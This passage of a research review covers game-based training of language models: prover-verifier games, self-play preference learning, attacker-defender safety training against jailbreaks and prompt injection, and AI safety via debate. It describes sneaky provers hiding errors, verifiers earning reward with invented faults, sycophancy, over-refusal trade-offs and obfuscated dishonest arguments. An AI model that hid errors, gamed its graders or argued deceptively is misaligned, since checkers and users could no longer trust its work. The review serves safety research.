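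### Helpful and sneaky provers

A discriminator that detects correctness can teach a generator to do more than imitate people, because a correct answer can earn the highest score even if it is unlike anything a person has written. People can also often recognise a good answer that they could not have produced, so a generator may learn more from their labels than from their examples. The danger is that the generator will find wrong answers that the discriminator accepts.

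Prover-verifier games, which Anil and colleagues introduced in 2021, train a verifier against a prover that can try to mislead it. The prover argues for an answer, and the less capable verifier decides whether to accept it. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reports that the early work covered yes-or-no questions, with provers that learned to argue convincingly for "yes". If a prover argues for "yes" even when the correct answer is "no", the verifier's best policy is to accept only arguments that nobody could make for a false answer.

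At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea to worked solutions of school mathematics problems. They wanted two properties:

- completeness, meaning that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them
- soundness, meaning that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover trying to fool it

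They prove that an idealised game has an equilibrium exactly when both properties are achievable. The verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover gives its best response, so the verifier has to choose a strategy that works against the prover's best attack. Real networks don't satisfy the proof's assumptions, and in the experiment they sought only an approximation.

One large model from the GPT-4 family played two provers, with an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. The verifier was a smaller model that had used about a thousandth as much computing power in its initial training. In each round, a fresh verifier learned to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from the original model and the provers of all earlier rounds. The provers then trained against it. Their reward depended on how far a solution's verifier score stood above the average for its batch:

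- a solution at or below the average earned −1 in either role
- above the average, the helpful prover earned the margin if the solution was correct and lost it if not
- above the average, the sneaky prover earned the margin if the solution was wrong and lost it if not

Suppose four solutions have verifier scores of 3, 2, 1 and −2, which average 1. The first is correct and the second is wrong. The helpful prover gets a reward of 2 for the first and −1 for the second, while the sneaky prover gets −2 and 1. The reward for each of the other two solutions is −1.

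The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to see. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. After one round, the sneaky solution was correct until the last line, where it multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. After three rounds, its arithmetic was correct, but it made Shawna five times as old as Aliya, which made Shawna's father 75.

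Kirchner and colleagues also asked human contractors to judge solutions within 45 seconds each. Training a prover only to get the right answer made its solutions long and eventually almost unreadable. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on these as on solutions from a less heavily trained prover. After training in the game, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and more often correct. People became worse at catching the sneaky prover, but this finding comes from a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws.

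Training the helpful prover to write readable solutions raised its accuracy only half as much as training for correctness alone, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. They suggested letting one model solve the problem freely and having another rewrite the solution so that it can be checked. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* follows this plan, with a solver rewarded for correctness and a translator that must be faithful to the solver's work, and reports no loss of accuracy.

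The verifier's size also mattered. Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes. A prover rewarded only for convincing the verifier, without being told whether its answers were right, eventually produced mostly wrong ones. This took longer with later verifiers, but there was no clear benefit to human checkers.

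The main experiment used known answers to label the verifier's examples and set the sign of the provers' rewards. It therefore shows how to make correct solutions easier to check, but not how to train a prover on problems whose answers nobody knows.

### When is checking easier than solving?

Without known answers, a verifier is useful only if it can separate good answers from bad ones more reliably than the generator can avoid the bad ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this as the generation-verification gap:

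gap = accuracy of the answers that the verifier keeps − accuracy of all the answers

Suppose a model writes ten answers, four of them right, and the verifier accepts three of the right ones and two of the wrong ones. Three of the five accepted answers are right, so accuracy rises from 40 to 60 per cent and the gap is 20 points. The verifier rejects a quarter of the right answers and accepts a third of the wrong ones, but it still raises accuracy because it accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. If it accepted half of each, it would keep two right answers and three wrong ones, accuracy would still be 40 per cent, and the gap would be zero.

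The example also suggests why this kind of improvement stops. If the model trained on the five accepted answers until it produced only answers like them, the same verifier would accept them all. The gap would then be zero, even though two in five answers would still be wrong. Song and colleagues had models check their own answers to school mathematics problems and retrained them on the ones that passed. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of model size. The answers also became less varied, as happened with the self-set problems in the previous section.

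Whether a gap exists depends on the task and the model. Four models from the Qwen-2 family had almost no gap on trivia questions, because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it either. Checking solutions to small sudoku puzzles, though easy in principle, was too hard for the three smaller models, which gained nothing from filtering their answers. The largest model raised its accuracy from about 9 to 26 per cent by filtering.

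When one model checked another's answers, the gap grew as the verifier became more capable and shrank as the generator did, because a stronger generator's remaining mistakes were harder to spot. A fixed verifier therefore becomes less useful as the generator improves. Combining checks helped somewhat. For the largest Qwen-2 model, the gap was 2.5 points with the best single method and 3.7 when an answer had to pass three.

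### Grading proofs, and grading the grader

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek tried to maintain the gap between verifier and generator by improving the verifier along with the generator. They wanted a model that could write proofs in ordinary mathematical language, which Lean can't check. Checking against known answers helps little, because a theorem may have no final number, and a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning.

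The verifier reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score of 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it is sound with minor errors, or 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs, and the verifier's reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and theirs. But the verifier could get the full reward by giving a bad proof the correct score of 0 while listing faults that didn't exist.

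To close it, the mathematicians also rated the verifier's criticisms, and Shao and colleagues used the ratings to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults are real and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward for accurate scoring by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. Since the meta-verifier supplied those ratings as well as the reward, they are weaker evidence than new human ratings would be.

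The generator had a related fault. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same answer, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier easily found mistakes. Its reward therefore has two parts:

reward = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score that the generator gives itself, and m is the rating of the generator's self-criticism. If m is 1 throughout, the rewards are:

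| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

When a proof has failed, the generator gets a higher reward for reporting the failure than for claiming success, and a still higher reward for fixing the proof. This gives it an incentive to look for its own mistakes before it finishes. But the formula compares the generator's self-assessment with the verifier's score, so if both miss an error, the generator still gets the full reward.

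As the generator improved, its proofs exposed the verifier's weaknesses and became new training material for it. At first, mathematicians labelled these proofs with the help of the verifier's comments. Later, Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The verifier examined each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked any faults it reported. If enough of the reports giving the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If no report held up, the proof counted as correct. The team sent unclear cases to human experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with expert judgment.

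The finished model writes and checks proofs. For the hardest problems, it started with 64 attempts, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and it reached gold-medal level both there and at the 2024 Chinese olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human entrant scored 90. When it didn't fully solve a problem, it could usually identify what was wrong with its own proof.

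The Putnam result goes beyond the best human entrants, which none of the self-play experiments in the previous two sections did. Neither the prover's training nor the grading of its proofs used an exact checker. The training still depended on human judgment through the marking scheme, the scored proofs and the rated criticisms, but the generator needed no human proofs to imitate.

Repeated checking works well when the verifier has some chance of detecting an error. If each check independently caught an error 20 per cent of the time, the chance that all 64 would miss it would be less than one in a million. But 64 checks by the same model are not independent. If the model can't recognise a certain kind of error at all, a proof containing that error passes every time, the automated procedure labels it correct, and the next verifier is trained to accept it.

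## Can games teach a model human preferences and safe behaviour?

Mathematicians usually agree on whether a proof is sound, but people often disagree about which of two chatbot replies is better. In RLHF, a reward model turns their comparisons into a single score for each answer, usually by the Bradley–Terry formula:

probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

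### When preferences go in a circle

Suppose three groups of people, all the same size, rank a brief, a detailed and a friendly answer to the same question.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brief | Detailed | Friendly |
| 2 | Detailed | Friendly | Brief |
| 3 | Friendly | Brief | Detailed |

Each person ranks the answers consistently, but two-thirds of people prefer brief to detailed, two-thirds prefer detailed to friendly, and two-thirds prefer friendly to brief. No set of scores can represent this, because the brief answer would have to score both higher and lower than the friendly one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a two-thirds preference means a gap of 0.69 between scores. Two such gaps would put the brief answer 1.39 above the friendly one and predict that 80 per cent of people prefer it, but only 33 per cent do.

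Now suppose group 1 makes up 36 per cent of people and the other two groups 32 per cent each. If raters compare every pair equally often, the brief answer gets the highest score, because it wins 52 per cent of its comparisons. A model trained only to maximise the score would always give the brief answer, even though 64 per cent of people prefer the friendly one.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the score with a game. Two models answer the same prompt. A preference model reads both answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. That probability is the first player's payoff, and the second player gets the remainder, so the payoffs always add up to one. Munos and colleagues look for the policy (a model's set of probabilities for its possible answers) with the best worst case:

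π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum, over all rivals π′, of P(π beats π′)

The game treats both players alike, so no rival can beat π* more than half the time on average. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this equilibrium policy the von Neumann winner. In the example with unequal groups, π* gives the brief answer 36 per cent of the time, the detailed one 28 per cent and the friendly one 36 per cent. A rival that always gives the friendly answer wins 0.36 × 0.64 + 0.28 × 0.32 + 0.36 × 0.5 of the comparisons, which is exactly half.

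If the groups are the same size, each answer appears a third of the time. Munos and colleagues argue that such a mixture reflects people's varied preferences better than one answer for everybody. But everyone still gets their least favourite answer a third of the time. A model given each user's group could do better.

### How training approaches the equilibrium

In Nash-MD, a method from Munos and colleagues, the model being trained and an opponent each write an answer. The reward is the preference model's estimate of the probability that the trained model's answer is better. A model that played only its latest copy might cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, so the opponent is a blend of the current model and the model before training. The game also penalises each player for moving away from its starting point. According to *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*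 (2026), this penalty ensures the game has only one equilibrium.

Munos and colleagues prove that Nash-MD converges to that equilibrium if the policy is a table with a separate probability for every possible answer. A language model has too many possible answers for such a table, so in practice the method is approximate and lacks this guarantee.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, use a simpler update. The model answers each prompt several times, and a preference model estimates each answer's win rate, w, against the model's answers in general. Training then aims for

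new probability = old probability × e^(η(w − ½))

where η sets the size of the step. With η = 1, an answer that wins 70 per cent of the time becomes 1.22 times as likely, and one that wins 30 per cent becomes 0.82 times as likely. Wu and colleagues prove that an idealised version approaches the equilibrium. With methods of this family, however, it is typically the average of all past versions that converges, as Munos and colleagues point out, whereas a developer would normally release the latest version.

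The experiments used 60,000 prompts, no human-written answers and a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters. The best model reached a length-adjusted win rate of 38.8 per cent against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction-following. The method raised this rate by more than 11 percentage points for each of two starting models. But AlpacaEval's judge is also a language model, so the gain is weaker evidence than one measured by human judges.

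*S-SPPO* (2026) found that this kind of training can degenerate when the preference model is overconfident about answers that mean the same thing. Suppose a model gives two such answers half the time each, and the preference model wrongly assigns one of them a 90 per cent chance of beating the other. If a match against itself counts as half a win, that answer has an average win rate of 70 per cent, so the update makes it more likely even though it is no better. Over many rounds, the model learns the preference model's errors. The proposed fix reduces the preference model's confidence when two answers are close in meaning. It raised the adjusted AlpacaEval win rate to 47.5 per cent.

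Better calibration doesn't remove errors that the preference model learned from people. If 60 per cent of raters prefer a confident false answer to every alternative, including a correct but hesitant one, the equilibrium policy always gives the false answer. Similarly, if raters favour agreement, the policy becomes sycophantic. The game combines conflicting preferences more faithfully than a single score does, but it doesn't test whether those preferences are well informed.

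### Training an attacker and a defender together

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding ways to disguise them so that the model complies. Training on known attacks leaves the model exposed to new ones. In attacker-defender training, one player therefore writes requests meant to draw out unsafe answers while the other learns to respond safely.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use a single model for both roles in a method called Self-RedTeam. The attacker receives a plain request and rewrites it. It disguises harmful requests and makes harmless ones look suspicious, and it earns a bonus for keeping the original intent. The defender replies. A safety classifier then decides whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether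 the reply was a refusal. If each part of the main reward is worth 1, the totals are:

| Request | Reply | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Safe, but not a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Safe answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

Without the harmless requests, the defender could earn the highest score by refusing everything. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) also uses one model in both roles, but its judge grades each reply from 1 to 5 and converts the grade into opposing rewards.

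Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that the game should not be zero-sum. If the attacker's reward is the opposite of the defender's, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither safe nor helpful. In their method, AdvGame, the attacker succeeds when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, so neither player gains from gibberish. They also train the attacker and defender as separate models, because a model that can write good attacks when prompted is not a safe defender. Their judge picks the better of two replies, which language models do more reliably than scoring each reply separately.

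### Safety and refusals

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) also train separate models in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. Their method, AdvGRPO, uses the group-average advantage from DeepSeek's recipe. All three teams trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a defender and tested it on harmful requests from HarmBench and WildJailbreak. They also measured how often it answered harmless requests that look dangerous, drawn from XSTest and another part of WildJailbreak.

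| Method | Successful attacks, HarmBench | Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 27.8 → 16.1% | 86.4 → 48.9% | 99.2 → 97.9% | 94.8 → 96.0% |
| AdvGame | 31.6 → 4.7% | 69.6 → 8.5% | 100 → 94.4% | 82.4 → 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 14-billion-parameter attacker | 18.8 → 4.7% | 85.9 → 21.2% | 99.2 → 88.8% | 95.6 → 93.6% |

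The starting figures differ because the teams scored replies differently, so the change within a row is more informative than a comparison between rows. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their defender answers more XSTest requests than AdvGame's, but they took AdvGame's result from Paulus and colleagues, whose scoring method also gave the untrained model a result 13 points lower. Under each team's own scoring, training left the XSTest result almost unchanged.

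The increase in unnecessary refusals depends on the model. When Paulus and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests it answered fell from 98.8 to 69.9 per cent. Self-RedTeam had a different side effect, cutting a 14-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval win rate from 36.9 to 21.0 per cent when the model was trained only on the game. Liu and colleagues had to mix in ordinary conversations to restore it. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) describes balancing safety and usefulness as a continuing challenge.

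### Does the attacker need to keep learning?

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training on a fixed set of attacks, using the 14-billion-parameter model and mixing ordinary conversations into both versions. Attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded 50.5 per cent of the time after training on fixed attacks and 37.2 per cent after self-play. On HarmBench the figures were 8.4 and 6.4 per cent, and on a third set of attacks there was no real difference.

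When Paulus and colleagues trained their attacker only to write in the correct format, without rewarding it for successful attacks, the defender failed on 16.6 per cent of WildJailbreak attacks. It failed on 8.5 per cent when the attacker kept learning. A learning attacker therefore roughly halved the failures, but most of the improvement from the initial 69.6 per cent did not require one. Changing the judge had a larger effect, with failures rising to 30.8 per cent when it scored replies one at a time.

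An attacker also benefits from an opponent that changes. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86 per cent of its attacks used the same tactic. When the defender learned too, no tactic accounted for more than 30 per cent. A changing defender doesn't always keep attacks varied, though. Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker settled on a narrow set of approaches even though its defender kept learning.

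*GPT-Red*, by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), covers attacks that use instructions meant to override a model's legitimate ones, including text hidden in web pages or emails. The attacker earns a reward when an attack succeeds, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing its original task. They too found that training against a single defender often narrowed the range of attacks. Adding many defenders with different weaknesses encouraged the attacker to adapt to each, much as AlphaStar's league did for StarCraft players. In a controlled comparison, defenders became more robust when trained against attackers that kept learning than against frozen attackers.

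OpenAI then used the finished attacker to generate training material for GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that this model had one-sixth as many failures on the company's hardest test of direct attacks as its best released model from four months earlier, with no loss of ordinary abilities. It attributes the gains to better resistance, not to refusing legitimate requests. The two models may differ in other ways, so unlike the controlled comparison, this one doesn't isolate the effect of self-play.

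### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Liu and colleagues prove that at an equilibrium of their zero-sum game, the defender responds safely to every request. They assume that an unsafe reply scores −1 and that a refusal never scores below 0. If the defender answered some request unsafely, the attacker could send that request every time, and the defender would score −1 each time. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, so the two strategies would not be an equilibrium.

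*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that this guarantees safety only on average. Suppose safe replies to a certain request score 0.5 and unsafe ones score −1, and the defender replies unsafely one time in ten. Its average score is 0.35. If the attacker can hold the defender's score to 0 with a different request, the attacker has no reason to send this one, and the equilibrium doesn't correct the fault. *MAGIC* therefore requires the defender's replies to be the best possible for every request, including those the attacker never sends. If every request has at least one safe reply, such as a refusal, this stronger equilibrium rules out unsafe replies entirely.

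In both proofs, "safe" means that the reward is not negative. A harmful reply that the judge mistakes for a safe one would satisfy the guarantee, and so would a defender that refused every request. The guarantee therefore depends on the judge's accuracy, and the defender's usefulness depends on the rewards for replies to harmless requests.

Neither proof shows that training will reach an equilibrium. Wen and colleagues say that computing their equilibrium exactly is generally intractable for language models because there are too many possible replies, so they train each player in turn against the current version of the other. This process can cycle without settling. The defender also trains only on requests the attacker writes, while the guarantee covers every possible request.

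Training can stall if one side gets too far ahead. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the defender dominates when both models start untrained, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. Almost every reply then earns the same reward, so the defender has little to learn from. Training the attacker first lowered the average success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on the finished defender from 32 to 22 per cent, although results varied widely between runs.

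A defender that rarely loses in training may therefore just have a weak opponent. In Liu and colleagues' runs, the judge eventually rated nearly all the defender's replies harmless. But an outside attacker that planned over several turns of conversation still succeeded in 62 to 80 per cent of cases against the three finished Qwen models they tested.

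## Why might debate let a weak judge train a stronger model?

An automated classifier can usually detect when a chatbot has given dangerous instructions, but checking whether a thousand-page proof is sound is much harder. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models on questions that are hard to check by having two models argue in front of a person, who only has to decide which one argued better.

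### The game and the hope behind it

Two copies of one model each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge picks a winner. The judge might be told to choose whichever debater said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, and both copies learn from the verdicts by self-play, as in Go.

Judging every debate would take too much human time, so a reward model supplies most of the verdicts, as in RLHF. After training, the developer can use the model's opening answer without running a debate.

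Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One debater, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of objections and replies rather than listing every advantage of every destination. A debater who abandons that line, for instance by suggesting Hawaii, loses.

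The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false answer consistent with everything the judge can check, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. If the claim holds, honest answers win more often and training favours them, but if it doesn't, the same rewards train models to mislead people. Irving and colleagues leave the question to experiments.

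### Reducing a long calculation to one line

Counting prime numbers shows how a judge could settle a question without doing the whole count. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She must split the range in half and give a count for each part. The counts have to add up to her total, so at least one must be wrong. Bob identifies a wrong count, and Alice has to split that part in the same way.

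| Disputed range | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 13 to 16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 15 to 16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 15 |

Alice now has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge checks four small sums, divides 15 by 3 and rules for Bob. If Alice had answered six and split her count correctly, Bob would have had no false count to dispute.

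Doubling the range adds only one round, so about a million numbers would take 20 rounds. The judge still has little to do, but Bob's task grows with the range, because the example works only if he knows the right count for every half.

### What the theorem says and assumes

Irving and colleagues make the idea precise by replacing the person with a program that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. What such a judge can decide depends on the help it gets:

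- Working alone, it can answer questions in the class P, which are those that a polynomial-time program can solve.
- If a single model offers an answer with supporting evidence, it can decide questions in NP. A completed sudoku is easy to check, for example, even if it was hard to find.
- If Alice makes one statement and Bob one reply, it can decide whether Alice has a statement that survives every possible reply.
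- If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length, it can decide everything in PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

The theorem shows that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play in the debate gives the right answer. Complexity theorists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP, and it includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

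The judge may need to read only a small part of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe a debate in which one debater, Alice, writes down the result of every operation in a calculation, and the other, Bob, points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. If each operation combines two yes-or-no values, the judge reads the location Bob gives, Alice's result there and its two inputs. That is log₂(m) + 3 bits for m operations, or 23 bits for a calculation with about a million operations. They prove that for any question an efficient debate can settle, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

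These results depend on strong assumptions:

- Both debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally.
- The judge applies a fixed rule and never makes a mistake.
- Any evidence that a debater reveals is genuine.

Using debate for training also assumes that training finds the optimal strategies and keeps them. Irving and colleagues describe how it might fail to keep them. Both copies of the model could become honest and, with no lies to practise on, forget how to expose them. One copy could then start lying again and win for a while. Irving and colleagues also call their complexity results "analogies only" and don't expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

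The theorem also assumes that the debaters know how the judge will rule, whereas a model in training has to learn this from the verdicts. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) analyse debaters who know only that the judge belongs to a given set of possible judges. They construct cases in which opposed debaters can never learn the right answers but cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. So even if competition is a good way to check answers, it may not be the best way to learn them.

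### An experiment with handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. They trained a small network, the judge, to recognise a digit from a few bright pixels chosen at random. With six pixels, it was right 59.4 per cent of the time. Two debaters then saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing six bright pixels in total. The judge chose whichever of the two digits looked more likely.

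With six pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9 per cent of the images. With four, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent. In both cases, the liar had to name a false digit in advance and stick to it. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar instead, the six-pixel result fell to 74.4 per cent.

The experiment shows that a judge can learn more from evidence chosen by opponents than from random evidence. It is very weak evidence about debate in language, because a pixel can't be false or ambiguous and the experimenters decided in advance which debater would be honest. The debaters also learned nothing, because a tree search chose their moves, using 10,000 trial lines of play per move and full access to the judge.

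With random pixels, the judge's errors were spread fairly widely over the digits, but in debate the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9. A 5, for example, could pass for an 8. An honest debater could have refuted this by revealing a dark pixel where an 8 would be bright, but the rules allowed debaters to reveal only bright pixels. The search had found a systematic weakness in the judge that the honest debater could not correct.

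### Obfuscated arguments

In the prime-counting example, Bob always knew which half was wrong. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as debaters and judges, and report in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often keep an opponent from knowing which part of an argument is wrong. They had already changed the rules to deal with simpler tricks, such as evading questions or using a word in two senses, but they found no fix for this one.

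They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a published number of 617 digits that is the product of two unknown primes. A fast test shows that the number has factors without finding them. The dishonest argument then goes as follows:

1. Alice claims that the number has no prime factors. Both debaters know this is false.
2. She splits her claim into two parts, that there is no factor below some value X and that there is none above it.
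3. Bob knows that at least one part is false but can't tell which. If he always could, he would be able to factor the number.
4. He has to guess, and Alice splits the part he chose in the same way.
5. After many rounds the dispute comes down to one small statement, which is almost certainly true. The judge checks it and rules for Alice.

With a thousand final statements and one of them false, a random choice would find the false one once in a thousand debates.

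The judge can't fix this by ruling against anyone who makes a long argument, because an honest debater may also need one. A dishonest opponent can then reply that it must contain a mistake somewhere. Whether the long argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees an objection that doesn't identify a fault, and any step the judge checks is probably correct.

Barnes and Christiano don't think debate would fail on the RSA example, because Bob could explain that a mistake in the proof behind the fast test would be much easier to find than a factor. But they could construct false arguments without any such giveaway for all the physics questions they had studied, including one about icebergs. They choose a relevant-sounding claim that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argue that it supports the answer, and repeat. Eventually the debater has enough false but plausible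 assumptions to defend almost anything.

They conclude that debate can be trusted only for arguments small enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough to fail only if many steps are wrong. This is much weaker than the PSPACE result. If the debaters have realistic computing power, the judge can rely only on conclusions they could have verified with it.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by requiring Alice to write out a complete argument in steps that a person could check. Bob looks for a faulty step, and the judge rules on that step alone. Bob no longer has to search through unwritten parts of the argument, so an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

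"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" proves that the number of human judgements needed is constant, however long the argument is. If a model drafted a legal contract, people would examine a fixed number of sentences instead of the whole document. Because people's answers vary, in one version a debater estimates the probability that a person would say yes at each step. The other debater can dispute an estimate, and the judge tests it by collecting answers. This works only if small errors in the estimates have a limited effect on the final result.

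A constant number of human judgements can still be very large. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a version in which the judge settles a dispute with 192 × d² × log 100 samples of human judgement, where d is at least 150, so the total is at least about 20 million. The proof requires that many samples. A real system might need far fewer, but the theorem alone doesn't show that the method would be affordable.

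Alice's task is also a serious obstacle. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model might reach an answer through short reasoning that people can't check, while a version they could check would be far too long to produce. Using the short reasoning to explore only part of the long version would save work, but it would allow obfuscated arguments again.

### Making the prover find the mistake

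Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, again lets Alice leave most of her argument unwritten. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice, the prover, splits a claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then has to pick a part and say whether his probability is too high or too low.

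When a person finally judges a part, Alice's reward is

reward = a × (h − p)

where p is Bob's probability and h is 1 if the person judges the part true and 0 if not. The value of a is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she accepted the estimate. Bob's reward is the opposite of hers.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which one. Bob gives each part a 90 per cent chance of being true. He can still say that the whole claim is certainly false, because he expects exactly one part to be false. If Alice picks a part at random and says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once. Her average reward is zero, so hiding the flaw from both debaters no longer helps her.

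A full debate repeats this process on the part Alice chose. Until the last round, her rewards depend on inconsistencies between Bob's successive estimates. The available reward grows each round, so an honest Alice can recover earlier losses once Bob or the human judge has to give the right answer.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find suitable probabilities. He repeatedly tests his estimates against Alice's own strategy and adjusts them until she can hardly distinguish them from the truth. They describe the computation required as comparable to Alice's, but the bound includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each split. This factor is 64 for two parts and over a billion for ten, so the proof supports debates that split claims into only a few parts at a time. The proof also doesn't show that ordinary training would teach a language model to estimate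 this well, which experiments with trained estimators would have to test.

### Why some true arguments lose

The protocol protects against false arguments, but in doing so it also rejects some true ones. Bob can defeat a delicate argument by expressing slight doubt about every part of it. An honest Alice therefore needs a stable split to win. A split is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of being wrong whenever each part has at most an ε probability of being wrong.

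Suppose a claim counts as true if most published studies support it, and two-thirds do. To overturn it, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong. If that quarter were chosen at random, each supporting study would have a 25 per cent chance of being wrong and the conclusion would certainly fail, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the claim, one error overturns it and ρ is 50. A proof that needs all of its 100 steps has a ρ of 100 if Alice splits it into those steps at once.

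Stability suits scientific and legal questions that rest on many pieces of evidence better than it suits long chains of deduction. Even with a stable argument, the reward guaranteed to an honest Alice is small in a deep debate. The theorem puts her average reward at 1 ÷ ρ^(d+1) or more, where d is the depth of the splitting. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, that minimum is 1/4,096, which errors in the judge's scores could easily outweigh.

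The July 2026 revision corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier preprint's main theorem. The corrected guarantee applies on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on the strategy Alice chose.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, remove both of these limitations for the same class of problems. Alice says which parts are true. Bob then either wins by showing that her split is too sensitive to errors or chooses a part to examine further. If Alice falsely claims that two-thirds of the studies support a conclusion, at least a quarter of those she lists must be wrong, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of catching her by picking one at random.

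Over five rounds, his chance of catching her falls to 1 in 1,024, so the debate needs several thousand repetitions to make that nearly certain. With 99 parts in each split, however, checking everything would require examining about 9.5 billion statements. Honesty is each debater's best policy whatever the other does, and that guarantee holds for every question.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if its only access to human judgement is through questions and answers. Handling less stable arguments would require further assumptions about how people judge.

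### True claims with a hidden purpose

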